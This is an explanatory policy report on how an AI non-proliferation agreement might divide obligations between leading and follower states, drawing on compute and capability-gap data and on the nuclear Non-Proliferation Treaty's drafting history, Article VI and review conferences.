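# Reciprocal obligations in AI non-proliferation agreements

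## What would an AI non-proliferation agreement require, and of whom?

An AI non-proliferation agreement would commit states without the most advanced artificial intelligence to stay out of its most dangerous development. The idea borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most states gave up the option of nuclear weapons while five kept theirs. As of late November 2026, there are drafts and voluntary statements for AI but no binding agreement of this kind. Much of the long argument over terms is about whether states that are behind would sign an agreement that left the leading states free to continue that development.

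Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, name four dangers that international limits might prevent: AI systems that escape human control, misuse by malicious groups, war between great powers, and an authoritarian regime that nobody can later remove. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that considers catastrophe the most likely result of building superhuman AI with present methods. An agreement could also rest on a narrower concern. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, is deeply sceptical of Chinese good faith but sees a shared interest in preventing the release of certain models, since a terrorist group with an AI-designed biological weapon would threaten both the United States and China.

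### Non-proliferation, arms control and disarmament

Non-proliferation means preventing a dangerous capability from spreading to states or groups that lack it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the standard case. Arms control means agreed limits on capabilities that the parties already have or could soon have. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads but left both with large arsenals. Disarmament means eliminating weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every party to destroy any chemical weapons it owns.

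AI blurs the line between non-proliferation and arms control. Nobody has yet built the superhuman systems that MIRI fears most, so a ban on them would be non-proliferation for a state far behind and arms control for a state that might build them in a few years. The label matters because McGuire expects Beijing to treat any limit on China's AI as arms control, which leading Chinese military strategists describe as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages.

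The leaders in AI are the states that host the most advanced developers: the United States and, some months behind, China. A follower is any state less capable in AI than the leader it bargains with. China is therefore a follower when it bargains with the United States and a leader when it bargains with France or Japan. Middle powers are followers with some economic, military or supply-chain weight, such as France, Japan and the Netherlands. The Netherlands qualifies because one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print advanced chips.

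### Who signs, and who has to act

States sign treaties, but companies train most AI models and own most of the hardware. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a running data collection by the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that each of the largest American cloud companies owns more AI computing power than all Chinese companies combined, not counting smuggled chips.

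A government can therefore keep its promise only to the extent that it can control these firms. The draft treaty condensed in MIRI's *Summary* addresses this by requiring each state neither to carry out forbidden training nor to permit it within its jurisdiction. Each state would also have a domestic agency enforce restrictions on research. The United States would then need a statute and a regulator before its promise changed anything at OpenAI or Google.

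The regulator could put pressure on at least two companies in many cases, because the developer often doesn't own the chips it uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from firms such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. American companies also build data centres abroad, and Chinese companies can rent capacity offshore, so the drafters of an agreement have to decide whether the duty depends on where the company is based or where the data centre is.

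### What the two sides can trade

The most obvious thing an agreement could require is restraint by followers, who could agree not to train models above a certain size or not to assemble the hardware for it. Leaders could also accept limits. These are reciprocal if they bind the leader in return for what the follower gives up, and they need not be the same as the follower's limits.

A leader can also offer compensation, such as technology, access or money, instead of limiting itself or in addition to doing so. The current example would be easing American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. McGuire, who led US policy on China and AI at the National Security Council under President Biden, recalls that Washington sent technical experts to the two countries' only AI safety dialogue, in 2024, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained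 about export controls. He takes this as a sign of bad faith, but it could equally have been an opening demand. McGuire is not a neutral source, but his account suggests that China would want looser controls in return for restraint.

Security can also serve as compensation. A security assurance is a promise to defend a state or not to attack it. Japan has lived without nuclear weapons under an American promise to defend it. MIRI's suggested path to an AI treaty starts with a promise not to attack, in which the United States and China jointly commit not to use AI for attacks such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A follower that fears what a leader's AI could do to its power grid might value such a commitment more than money.

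Reciprocity can take several forms. Under identical reciprocity, both sides accept the same limit, as with New START's warheads. Under unequal reciprocity, both accept limits but at different levels, as when the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Under compensatory reciprocity, the follower restrains itself and the leader gives it something else in return. Mahmood (2026) points out in a newspaper column, *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, that the American treaties with Moscow set identical caps because the two sides were already roughly equal. The United States and China are not equal in AI, and the United States and France are much less equal, so the unequal and compensatory forms need to be taken seriously.

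Any of these promises can be binding or voluntary. A state that ignores a binding commitment breaks international law. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was binding. The 2024 understanding between the American and Chinese presidents that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons was a political statement, not a treaty. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, is also voluntary. It provides for internal controls and outside audits, but Mahmood notes that nothing in it legally compels the signatories. A binding commitment may still be unenforceable, and states do break treaties, but it usually requires changes in domestic law, which would then apply to the companies.

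### Compute, FLOP and chips

Most proposals for limiting AI work by controlling hardware, because software is easy to copy and hard to detect. An AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers to improve the model's outputs, and each adjustment takes arithmetic. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP, and the size of a training run is measured by its total FLOP, called its training compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

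Specialised chips do this arithmetic. The usual yardstick is the H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022 and can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. At that rate, a single H100 would take about 330 years to complete a training run the size of GPT-4's, and ten thousand would take about twelve days. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

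Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed by the H100's and multiply by the number of chips. Huawei's newest chip counts for roughly half an H100, and Google's TPUv7 for about 2.3. The conversion ignores memory and software, so it probably overstates what Huawei's chips can do. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026.

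An agreement can limit training runs or chips. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute, measured in FLOP, above which a run is banned, monitored or must be reported. MIRI's draft sets its general ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. A stockpile limit caps how many items, such as warheads or chips, a party may hold at one time. The chips a party already has largely determine its breakout time, which is how long it would need, after deciding to break a limit, to obtain what the limit forbids.

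Hardware is also an attractive focus because few companies supply it. Nvidia supplies over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, and TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

### How far apart the parties are

The size of the gap between the two sides determines what each has to offer. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow down only as much as their companies' lead over China allows. Qian quotes this passage in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* to ask how large a lead would ever feel large enough.

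The longest data series on AI capability comes from Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single index. From 2023 to December 2025, when the data end, every model at the frontier of that index was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had seen. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the frontier, while the tests DeepSeek chose implied a gap of only two months. Much of that disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent. On CAISI's own unpublished software task, they scored 44 and 78 percent.

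McGuire also uses eight months. Estimates from later in 2026 are similar. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months, and Mahmood's column gives six to twelve. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap may reach nine months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives six to seven months, but adds that the gap would be thirteen or fourteen if Chinese developers could not follow American ones so closely by training on the outputs of their models and reusing methods they have already shown to work. If that is right, following American developers closely cuts China's lag roughly in half.

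Two other figures measure the gap in performance rather than time. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a 2.7 percent gap from Stanford's AI Index, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, gives around 3 percent. A small difference in scores can still take many months to close, as the GPQA result shows, so these percentages do not refute the estimates in months.

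There is little data on other countries. Mistral, the leading French developer, released a model in May 2025 that scored about 135 on Epoch AI's index, level with an Anthropic model from October 2024, so it was at least six months behind. This comparison rests on a single model that is well over a year old, and the error bars are wide. Mahmood estimates that Russia is as much as four years behind. But followers can get models without building them, because developers of open-weight models publish the trained weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of these trailed the best closed models by only four months on average. If an agreement barred followers from training dangerous models but left leaders free to publish them, followers could still download them.

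In computing power the gap is far wider, and the estimates depend heavily on what one counts.

| What the estimate counts | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing power produced in 2026 | China at about 2% of US firms' output | McGuire |
| China's own production of AI computing power | About 4% of the US level | Mahmood |
| Huawei's output against Nvidia's, 2026 | 880,000 against 23 million H100-equivalents, under 4% | Epoch AI |
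| Chips owned at the end of 2025, without smuggled ones | Chinese companies hold just over 5% of the world total | Epoch AI |
| Chips that ended up in each country since 2022 | US 72%, China about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Total AI computing power | US has roughly 16 times China's | 80,000 Hours |

The 2 and 4 percent figures may not conflict. Neither McGuire nor Mahmood sets out a calculation, but Huawei's output is 3.8 percent of Nvidia's. If Nvidia supplies about 60 percent of American firms' total output, Huawei's output is about 2 percent of that total. This rough reconstruction leaves out China's smaller chipmakers.

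China holds a larger share of the world's chips than its own factories could supply because it also buys, rents and smuggles American ones. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, about a third of China's total computing power. The two leading countries' shares of 72 and 10 percent leave about 18 percent for all other countries combined. In older data, from May 2025, Epoch AI described the roles of Germany, Japan and France as marginal.

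The gaps in training compute and capability do not move in step. In July 2025, Alibaba released a Qwen model and xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that the Qwen model took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and the speculative estimate for Grok 4 is a hundred times as much. Their index scores were 145 and 147, a difference well within the margin of error. A follower with few chips can come uncomfortably close to a leader for a while, so the leader benefits from the follower's restraint.

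### Putting the claim in testable form

The claim at issue is that followers will accept binding limits only if the leaders accept them too. This is so loosely stated that almost no evidence could refute it. A state with no chips and no developers gives up nothing by signing, so its signature proves little. If any duty counts as a limit on the leader, even a duty to file reports, nearly every conceivable treaty would confirm the claim.

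A strong, testable version of the reciprocity claim is that a follower that could realistically build the forbidden capability will not make a binding promise to forgo it unless the leader accepts a legal limit on something the leader would otherwise have done. Compensation and security assurances would not be enough. One capable state that signed in return for technology or protection alone would disprove this version. A weaker version, that limits on leaders bring in more followers or keep them in longer, is more likely to be true, but testing it requires comparing many states. Complaints about unfairness are poor evidence for either version, because governments complain in order to bargain. Better evidence would be a state that refused to sign until the agreement included a limit on the leader, or a state that left after the leader broke its commitment.

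Even under McGuire's proposal, the United States gives something up, though later and from a much stronger position. He thinks Washington should tighten export controls until its lead reaches eighteen or twenty-four months, and that only then would Beijing negotiate in earnest. He expects the prospect of "even modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities" to bring Beijing to the table.

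## How does the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty divide obligations?

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has 191 parties, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). The total includes North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. The treaty's eleven articles, reproduced in full in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, define followers' obligations far more exactly than leaders'.

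### Duties in the text

Article IX divides the parties into two classes. A nuclear-weapon state is one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, whose first explosion came in October 1964. India exploded its first device in 1974, so it could enter the treaty only by giving up its weapons. Moving the date would take an amendment, which every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty must approve under Article VIII. An AI agreement with a clause of this kind would need its own date and its own qualifying event. China's lag in AI is short enough that shifting the date by a year could move it from one class to the other.

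Under Article I, a nuclear-weapon state promises not to hand nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help a non-nuclear-weapon state make them. Under Article II, a non-nuclear-weapon state promises not to accept, make or otherwise acquire them. The wording is nearly symmetrical, but non-nuclear-weapon states bear the greater burden. Article I leaves a nuclear-weapon state free to build and deploy as many warheads as it likes, and even to help another nuclear-weapon state do the same.

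Article III adds detailed inspection requirements. Every non-nuclear-weapon state must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, monitor all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities to detect any diversion to weapons. The treaty calls this monitoring safeguards. The original members had to open talks on a safeguards agreement with the agency within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and later members by the day they joined. Each agreement had to take effect within eighteen months of the start of talks. Nuclear-weapon states do not have to accept safeguards at home, but no party may export nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state without safeguards.

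Article IV compensates states that forgo nuclear weapons by recognising an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. It also commits parties to help others develop that energy if they can, especially in poorer regions, but sets no amounts or timetable. Article V promised cheap nuclear explosions for civil engineering, an idea that was briefly popular in the 1960s and came to nothing. It specified that the price would exclude research costs, which is more detail than the treaty gives on disarmament.

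Under Article VI, each party undertakes to pursue "negotiations in good faith on effective measures" to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and to bring about nuclear disarmament. Each also undertakes to negotiate a treaty on general and complete disarmament, an old UN phrase for abolishing nearly all armed forces. The article specifies no warhead numbers, forum, inspections or deadline beyond that "early date". Nobody can therefore name the day on which the United States was late with disarmament, as one can for a non-nuclear-weapon state that is late with its safeguards agreement.

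The followers did get two procedural ways to apply pressure. Article VIII provided for a conference after five years to review how the treaty was working, with more at five-year intervals if a majority wanted them. Article X set an initial term of twenty-five years, after which a majority would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period.

### How the negotiators reached this balance

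The treaty's division of obligations began as a simple exchange of promises. In 1961, Ireland sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution under which the nuclear powers would promise not to pass on their weapons, and all other states would promise not to acquire or build any (Harries, *Disarmament as Politics*, 2015). By 1965, the states without weapons wanted more. Resolution 2028, adopted that November, called for "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers, and for a treaty that would be a step towards disarmament. The resolution was easy to support because states did not have to define that balance. It passed by 93 votes to none, with Cuba, France, Guinea, Pakistan and Romania abstaining (UN General Assembly, *U.N. General Assembly Resolution on Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 1966).

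Serious drafting had to wait until the United States and the Soviet Union settled a dispute over a proposed NATO fleet. The United States had been considering arming the fleet with nuclear missiles and crewing it with several allies, possibly including West Germany. The Soviet Union regarded this as a form of proliferation, and by late 1966 the two governments had ended the plan. So Article I did prevent the United States from doing something it might otherwise have done. But the restriction was a concession to the other leader, and West Germany, the follower most affected, had wanted the fleet.

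On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical draft treaties to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva. *Disarmament and Related Matters*, the United Nations yearbook chapter on 1967, reports that the drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, as a declared intention. Article III was blank because the two governments couldn't agree on inspection. Canada and three Soviet allies supported the text without reservations. Other governments, several of them close American allies, asked for changes.

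| State | What it asked for | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| India | An end to the nuclear powers' own production of nuclear weapons; security assurances | Neither in the treaty, which it refused to sign |
| Sweden | A package with a test ban and an end to the production of bomb material; safeguards that would gradually cover the nuclear powers' civilian plants | Firmer wording in Article VI; voluntary American and British offers to admit inspectors |
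| Romania | A separate article on specific steps towards destroying nuclear weapons; a promise never to use them against signatories | Neither |
| Mexico | A disarmament duty in the binding articles, not just in the preamble | Article VI, in weaker words than its own |
| United Arab Republic (Egypt) | Security guarantees from the nuclear powers | A Security Council resolution, outside the treaty |
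| Brazil | The right to build nuclear explosives for peaceful use; a firm undertaking to halt the arms race | Article V's offer of explosions as a service |
| Italy | A fixed, renewable term with a way out at the end | The 25-year term |

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union made clear that there would be no treaty if others insisted on specific disarmament measures. Jorge Castañeda, the Mexican ambassador who introduced the wording behind Article VI, accepted this. He told the committee that demanding such measures would amount to "opposing the very existence of a nonproliferation treaty", and he called his own clause an "imperfect obligation". The superpowers still weakened it. Mexico's version bound only the nuclear-weapon states and named the agreements they should aim for, including a test ban. The final article binds every party, and the only agreement it names is one on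 general and complete disarmament.

Sweden gave way for a different reason. Its ambassador, Alva Myrdal, conceded that a state can hardly take on a legal duty to reach an agreement, since agreement also depends on the other side. That is a good argument against promising a Soviet-American arms treaty in advance, but a weaker one against India's demand, because each nuclear power could have stopped making warheads without anyone's consent. The nuclear powers refused because they didn't want to stop. Sweden then pressed for tighter language and contributed the words "at an early date".

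American allies objected too, in private and sometimes in public. Franz Josef Strauss, a leading figure on the West German right, called the treaty a new Versailles "of cosmic dimensions". Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, admitted to the Soviet ambassador that it was hard to get nations to be seen to "sign on to third-class nuclear status". A formerly classified history released by the U.S. Department of State (2018) lists amendments from seven governments in early 1968 alone and includes the heading "Problem Countries". West Germany and Japan wanted the text to include a commitment to disarmament while they negotiated with Washington over their nuclear protection. Harries concludes that this protection offset the sacrifice for the allies, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that followers will sign only if leaders accept limits.

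The time limit and the review conferences also came out of these consultations. The West German chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, said he couldn't bind younger Germans for ever, and Italy's ambassador compared a permanent treaty to an "iron corset". British officials planned to tell Bonn that regular reviews would let the non-nuclear states "hold a pistol to the heads" of the nuclear ones. Myrdal asked what would happen if a review found progress unsatisfactory. Sweden proposed making lack of disarmament an explicit ground for leaving the treaty. The sponsors refused, so a dissatisfied state could do little at a review except block the final document.

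The last joint draft reached Geneva on 11 March 1968, four days before the committee expected to adjourn. Brazil's delegate welcomed it as an improvement but described the drafters as only gradually approaching conformity with resolution 2028, according to the record of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament. In June the General Assembly endorsed the finished treaty by 95 votes to 4 with 21 abstentions, as the United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968) records. The roll call kept by the IAEA lists India, Brazil, Argentina and France among the abstainers. Resolution 2028, which called for the balance the treaty was supposed to provide, had drawn five abstentions.

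Sweden is hard to reconcile with the strong version of the reciprocity claim. It had studied building a bomb, had the industry to do it, and had no formal promise of defense from an ally. It asked for binding limits on the nuclear powers, failed to get them, and signed in 1968 anyway. Article VI could count as a legal limit, but it did not require Washington to give up anything it was planning to do. A better defense of the reciprocity claim is that Sweden had reason to expect limits. The heads of the American and British delegations both told the committee that disarmament should follow, and the British minister, Fred Mulley, warned that without some progress the treaty "will not last". On the day of signature, President Johnson announced that Moscow had agreed to talks on strategic missiles.

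India appears to fit the strong version, since it insisted on limits for the nuclear powers and never signed. But Harries points out that India was already moving towards a weapon by the mid-1960s. It may have welcomed a principled reason to refuse.

### What does Article VI require?

On the narrow reading, Article VI requires states only to negotiate in good faith. The drafting history supports this reading because delegates tried and failed to tie non-proliferation to specific disarmament measures, a point Harries credits to Christopher Ford, a scholar and American official. The nuclear powers also stress that the duty falls on "each of the Parties". France has long treated its own nuclear disarmament as part of the much larger project of general and complete disarmament, which makes it a distant prospect.

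The nuclear powers disagree about who should move first. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the American delegate, Christopher Yeaw, said that all five had responsibilities under Article VI and pointed to China's build-up. China's delegate, Sun Xiaobo, answered that the country with the largest arsenal had "special and primary responsibilities" and was trying to shift them onto others. He said that China had no interest in the multilateral talks Washington was proposing. China argues here as a follower in relation to the United States, although the treaty classes it as a leader.

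The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, took a broader view in 1996. The General Assembly had asked it whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons could ever be lawful, and in its answer all fourteen judges agreed that states have an obligation to pursue in good faith "and bring to a conclusion" negotiations on disarmament. Article VI doesn't contain that phrase. The argument for reading it in is that a duty to negotiate means little if a party can talk forever. But the opinion was advisory, the Assembly hadn't asked about Article VI, and, as Myrdal objected, no state can conclude a negotiation by itself.

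The narrow reading seems closer to what the negotiators intended, but it still requires the nuclear powers to negotiate. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, points out that no nuclear-armed states are currently negotiating with one another to limit or reduce their arsenals, and he argues that none of the five can credibly claim to comply. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for disarmament. The United States could reply that it has proposed talks, and Russia that it offered to keep to the old limits for another year. A court might settle whether an offer that the other side is sure to reject counts as good faith.

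In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had carried out 67 nuclear tests between 1946 and 1958, filed cases at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states to enforce the obligation to negotiate disarmament. *Is UK disarmament quite so irrelevant?*, published by BASIC, a London think tank on nuclear policy, judged the effort unlikely to achieve much. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction, so only the cases against them proceeded. Of the three, only Britain had signed the NPT, so the claims against India and Pakistan rested on customary law.

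In October 2016 the court dismissed all three cases without deciding what Article VI means. It found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed, because the respondents could not have known that the islands opposed their conduct. The vote was nine to seven in two of the cases and eight to eight in the British case, which the president decided with a casting vote. A separate suit in the American courts failed in 2017, when an appeals court held that American judges could not enforce Article VI. The followers therefore had no court that would apply the favourable interpretation the advisory opinion had given them two decades earlier.

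### What the nuclear powers have done

The nuclear powers cut their combined number of warheads by more than four-fifths between 1986 and 2025. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world had about 70,000 in 1986. By January 2025 there were 12,241, 90 percent of them American or Russian, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Both totals include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

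It is harder to say how much of this the NPT caused. The big cuts came from Soviet-American treaties and unilateral withdrawals as the Cold War ended, and both governments had reasons apart from the NPT to make them. Egeland (2017), in *The Road to Prohibition*, observes that diplomatic meetings on disarmament seldom produce materially significant agreements. Article VI may have given reformers in Washington and Moscow an extra argument for the cuts, but it doesn't look like the main cause.

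The non-nuclear states had real leverage only once, in 1995, when the treaty's first twenty-five years, which began in 1970, ended and a majority of its parties had to decide how to extend it. They could have extended it for a fixed period and asked for results before renewing it again. Instead, on 11 May 1995, they extended it indefinitely in exchange for a stronger review process and a list of objectives: a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests by 1996, early negotiations on a ban on producing material for bombs, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals. The conference also passed a resolution, important to the Arab states, in favour of a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

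Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has still not entered into force because it lacks ratification from nine required states, including the United States, Russia and China. In 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *The 11th NPT RevCon*, governments were still calling for talks on bomb material to begin. The Middle East zone free of nuclear weapons doesn't exist. By 2015 the Arab League was threatening to reconsider the 1995 extension, but BASIC remarked that nobody could see how it would do so. The non-nuclear states had made a permanent commitment in exchange for promises of future action, so they had nothing left to withhold when those promises were not kept.

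Later review conferences produced more promises. In 2000, the nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, as part of thirteen practical steps. One step set a goal of finishing negotiations on a treaty on bomb material within five years. Another called for preserving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States left in 2002. The 2010 conference agreed on a plan of 64 actions and called for a 2012 conference on the Middle East zone, which the organisers postponed and never held.

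The parties have agreed on a full final document at only four of their eleven review conferences, in 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010. The 1980 and 1990 conferences failed mainly over disarmament, particularly the test ban. The three latest failures had other immediate causes. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over the Middle East zone, and Russia did so in 2022 over references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant that its troops occupied. In 2026 the obstacle was Iran, which American and Israeli forces had attacked in February. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) describes each of the three as a deadlock over a single regional issue.

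Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) attributes the failure to differing views on nuclear disarmament, but diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons, and that Iran refused it. Kimball would have good reason to blame the nuclear powers' record on disarmament, so his emphasis on Iran is persuasive. The failed conferences are therefore poor evidence that states without nuclear weapons are rebelling over Article VI.

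The drafts from the 2026 review conference reveal more than its collapse. The first expressed regret that New START had expired and called on Washington and Moscow to begin negotiating a successor covering all types of nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*. That call was gone by the final draft. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that the five nuclear-weapon states, who agreed on little else, worked together to remove any commitment to begin disarmament negotiations or even to pursue discussions urgently. The final draft called only for "constructive dialogue" that "could facilitate future arms control discussions". The majority did keep language supporting the test-ban treaty, over American objections. None of it took effect, because the conference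 president saw no consensus and never put the document forward. Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural agreement on improving the reviews. The next conference is in 2031.

New START expired in February 2026. Russia offered to observe its limits for one more year, but Washington didn't take up the offer. The American and Russian arsenals now have no agreed limits for the first time since 1972. BASIC reports that all the nuclear-armed states are modernising their forces and that China, India, Pakistan and North Korea are expanding theirs. France has also announced an expansion. No treaty now caps the number of warheads held by any of the five nuclear-weapon states, while the non-nuclear states' promises are permanent and subject to inspection.

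### The prohibition treaty

States that had lost patience with the slow progress under Article VI wrote a separate treaty. The essay *Disarmament Diplomacy and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* traces the movement behind it to the NPT's review process. In 2013 and 2014, governments held three conferences on what nuclear explosions do to people, a subject on which the nuclear powers had no special standing. A UN working group followed in 2016, and in July 2017 a negotiating conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to one. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against it.

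The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons entered into force on 22 January 2021. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons to Hold Third*, it forbids its parties to develop, test, produce, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to allow them on their territory. The same rules apply to every party. A nuclear-armed state may join if it commits to destroying its weapons under a binding plan, for which the parties set a maximum of ten years in 2022. Article VI of the NPT has no such deadline, but this one binds only states that join the treaty, and no nuclear-armed state has joined. Nearly all the states that have joined had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT, so they gave up little more by joining.

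Membership growth has slowed as well. The nuclear weapons ban treaty had 73 parties in February 2025 and 75 when its first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026. Another 26 states have signed but not ratified it, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026).

All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, while 46 countries outside the treaty attended as observers. It ended on 4 December with an agreed declaration, which the NPT conference in May had failed to produce. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that the declaration calls an immediate end to reliance on nuclear weapons "imperative" and asks nuclear states to keep their weapons under human control as AI enters command and warning systems. The parties also set up a UN-managed programme to match communities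 harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help, but postponed creating a trust fund to pay for it.

Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the conference had still influenced the nuclear powers. In the days around it, Britain opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests, and France widened its compensation law for test victims. Both steps concern past tests and do not change either country's arsenal. Participants also affirmed that the new treaty complements the NPT, according to VNA's *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. Supporters of the new treaty object to the NPT's inequality but still want its protection against new nuclear states.

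## Did other states' nuclear restraint depend on disarmament?

In Project Syndicate's *Is Nuclear Proliferation Back?*, the political scientist Joseph Nye recalls that President Kennedy expected two dozen states to have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today. The nuclear powers cut their arsenals but never gave them up, so full disarmament can't have been a condition of everyone else's restraint. Other states may still have held back because they expected disarmament, or because they saw enough progress to stay patient, but that is much harder to test.

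### The linkage argument

The "linkage hypothesis" is the claim that disarmament by the nuclear powers makes other states more willing to hold back. Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, distinguishes two forms. In direct linkage, a nuclear power's weapons or policies prompt another state to seek nuclear weapons. In indirect linkage, a state that resents the lack of disarmament stops helping to enforce nonproliferation rules, which makes it easier for a third state to build a bomb.

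In *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, a Belfer Center summary for policymakers, Knopf lists five ways that disarmament could encourage other states' nuclear restraint. The simplest is that a state that fears a nuclear power has less need of a bomb if that power disarms, though a state that fears only a non-nuclear neighbour gains nothing. Under the treaty, states can also trade cooperation on inspections for steps on disarmament. Disarmament could change norms if other states have learned from the nuclear powers' conduct that important countries own nuclear weapons. Visible disarmament also gives domestic opponents of a weapons programme an argument against it. Finally, people who think that someone has broken a bargain with them often refuse to cooperate, even when refusing hurts them. Knopf considers this sense of unfairness, together with norms, the most powerful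 reason to expect a link between disarmament and restraint.

Most critics answer that other factors, chiefly regional rivalries, drive proliferation. Some expect American disarmament to increase proliferation, because allies who feel exposed would build their own weapons. New Paradigms Forum's *Disarmament Versus Nonproliferation?*, written by a former official, adds that proliferation problems got worse over two decades in which the superpowers' arsenals shrank sharply.

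Knopf replies that non-nuclear states look for signs that the nuclear powers intend to keep their weapons for ever, rather than judging by warhead totals. He thinks American ratification of the test ban would be an especially strong signal to the contrary. On reverse linkage, his research found that allies judge American protection by the quality of the relationship and the extent of defence cooperation, not by the size of the arsenal. Recent European worries fit that finding. The European Leadership Network (2026) connects talk of a European deterrent with fear of Russia and doubts about American commitment, neither of which has much to do with warhead numbers.

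Knopf observes that the case against linkage fails in some circumstances and infers that some degree of linkage probably exists. This inference is weak. Evidence of linkage would have to show that states behaved differently because of what the nuclear powers did. Reif (2013) proposes an example. He finds it hard to imagine that the non-nuclear states would have made the treaty permanent in 1995 if the nuclear powers had denied any duty to disarm. He is probably right, but the nuclear powers only had to repeat and elaborate a promise that year, which is much easier than accepting a limit.

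### Did the size of the arsenal matter?

Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, tested the argument statistically. He compared the size of the American arsenal since 1945 with whether other states explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, whether states supplied sensitive nuclear technology to others, and how members of the UN Security Council voted on proliferation. He found no relationship between arsenal size and any of these outcomes. He argues that American nuclear posture explains little once one accounts for states' security, economic and political circumstances.

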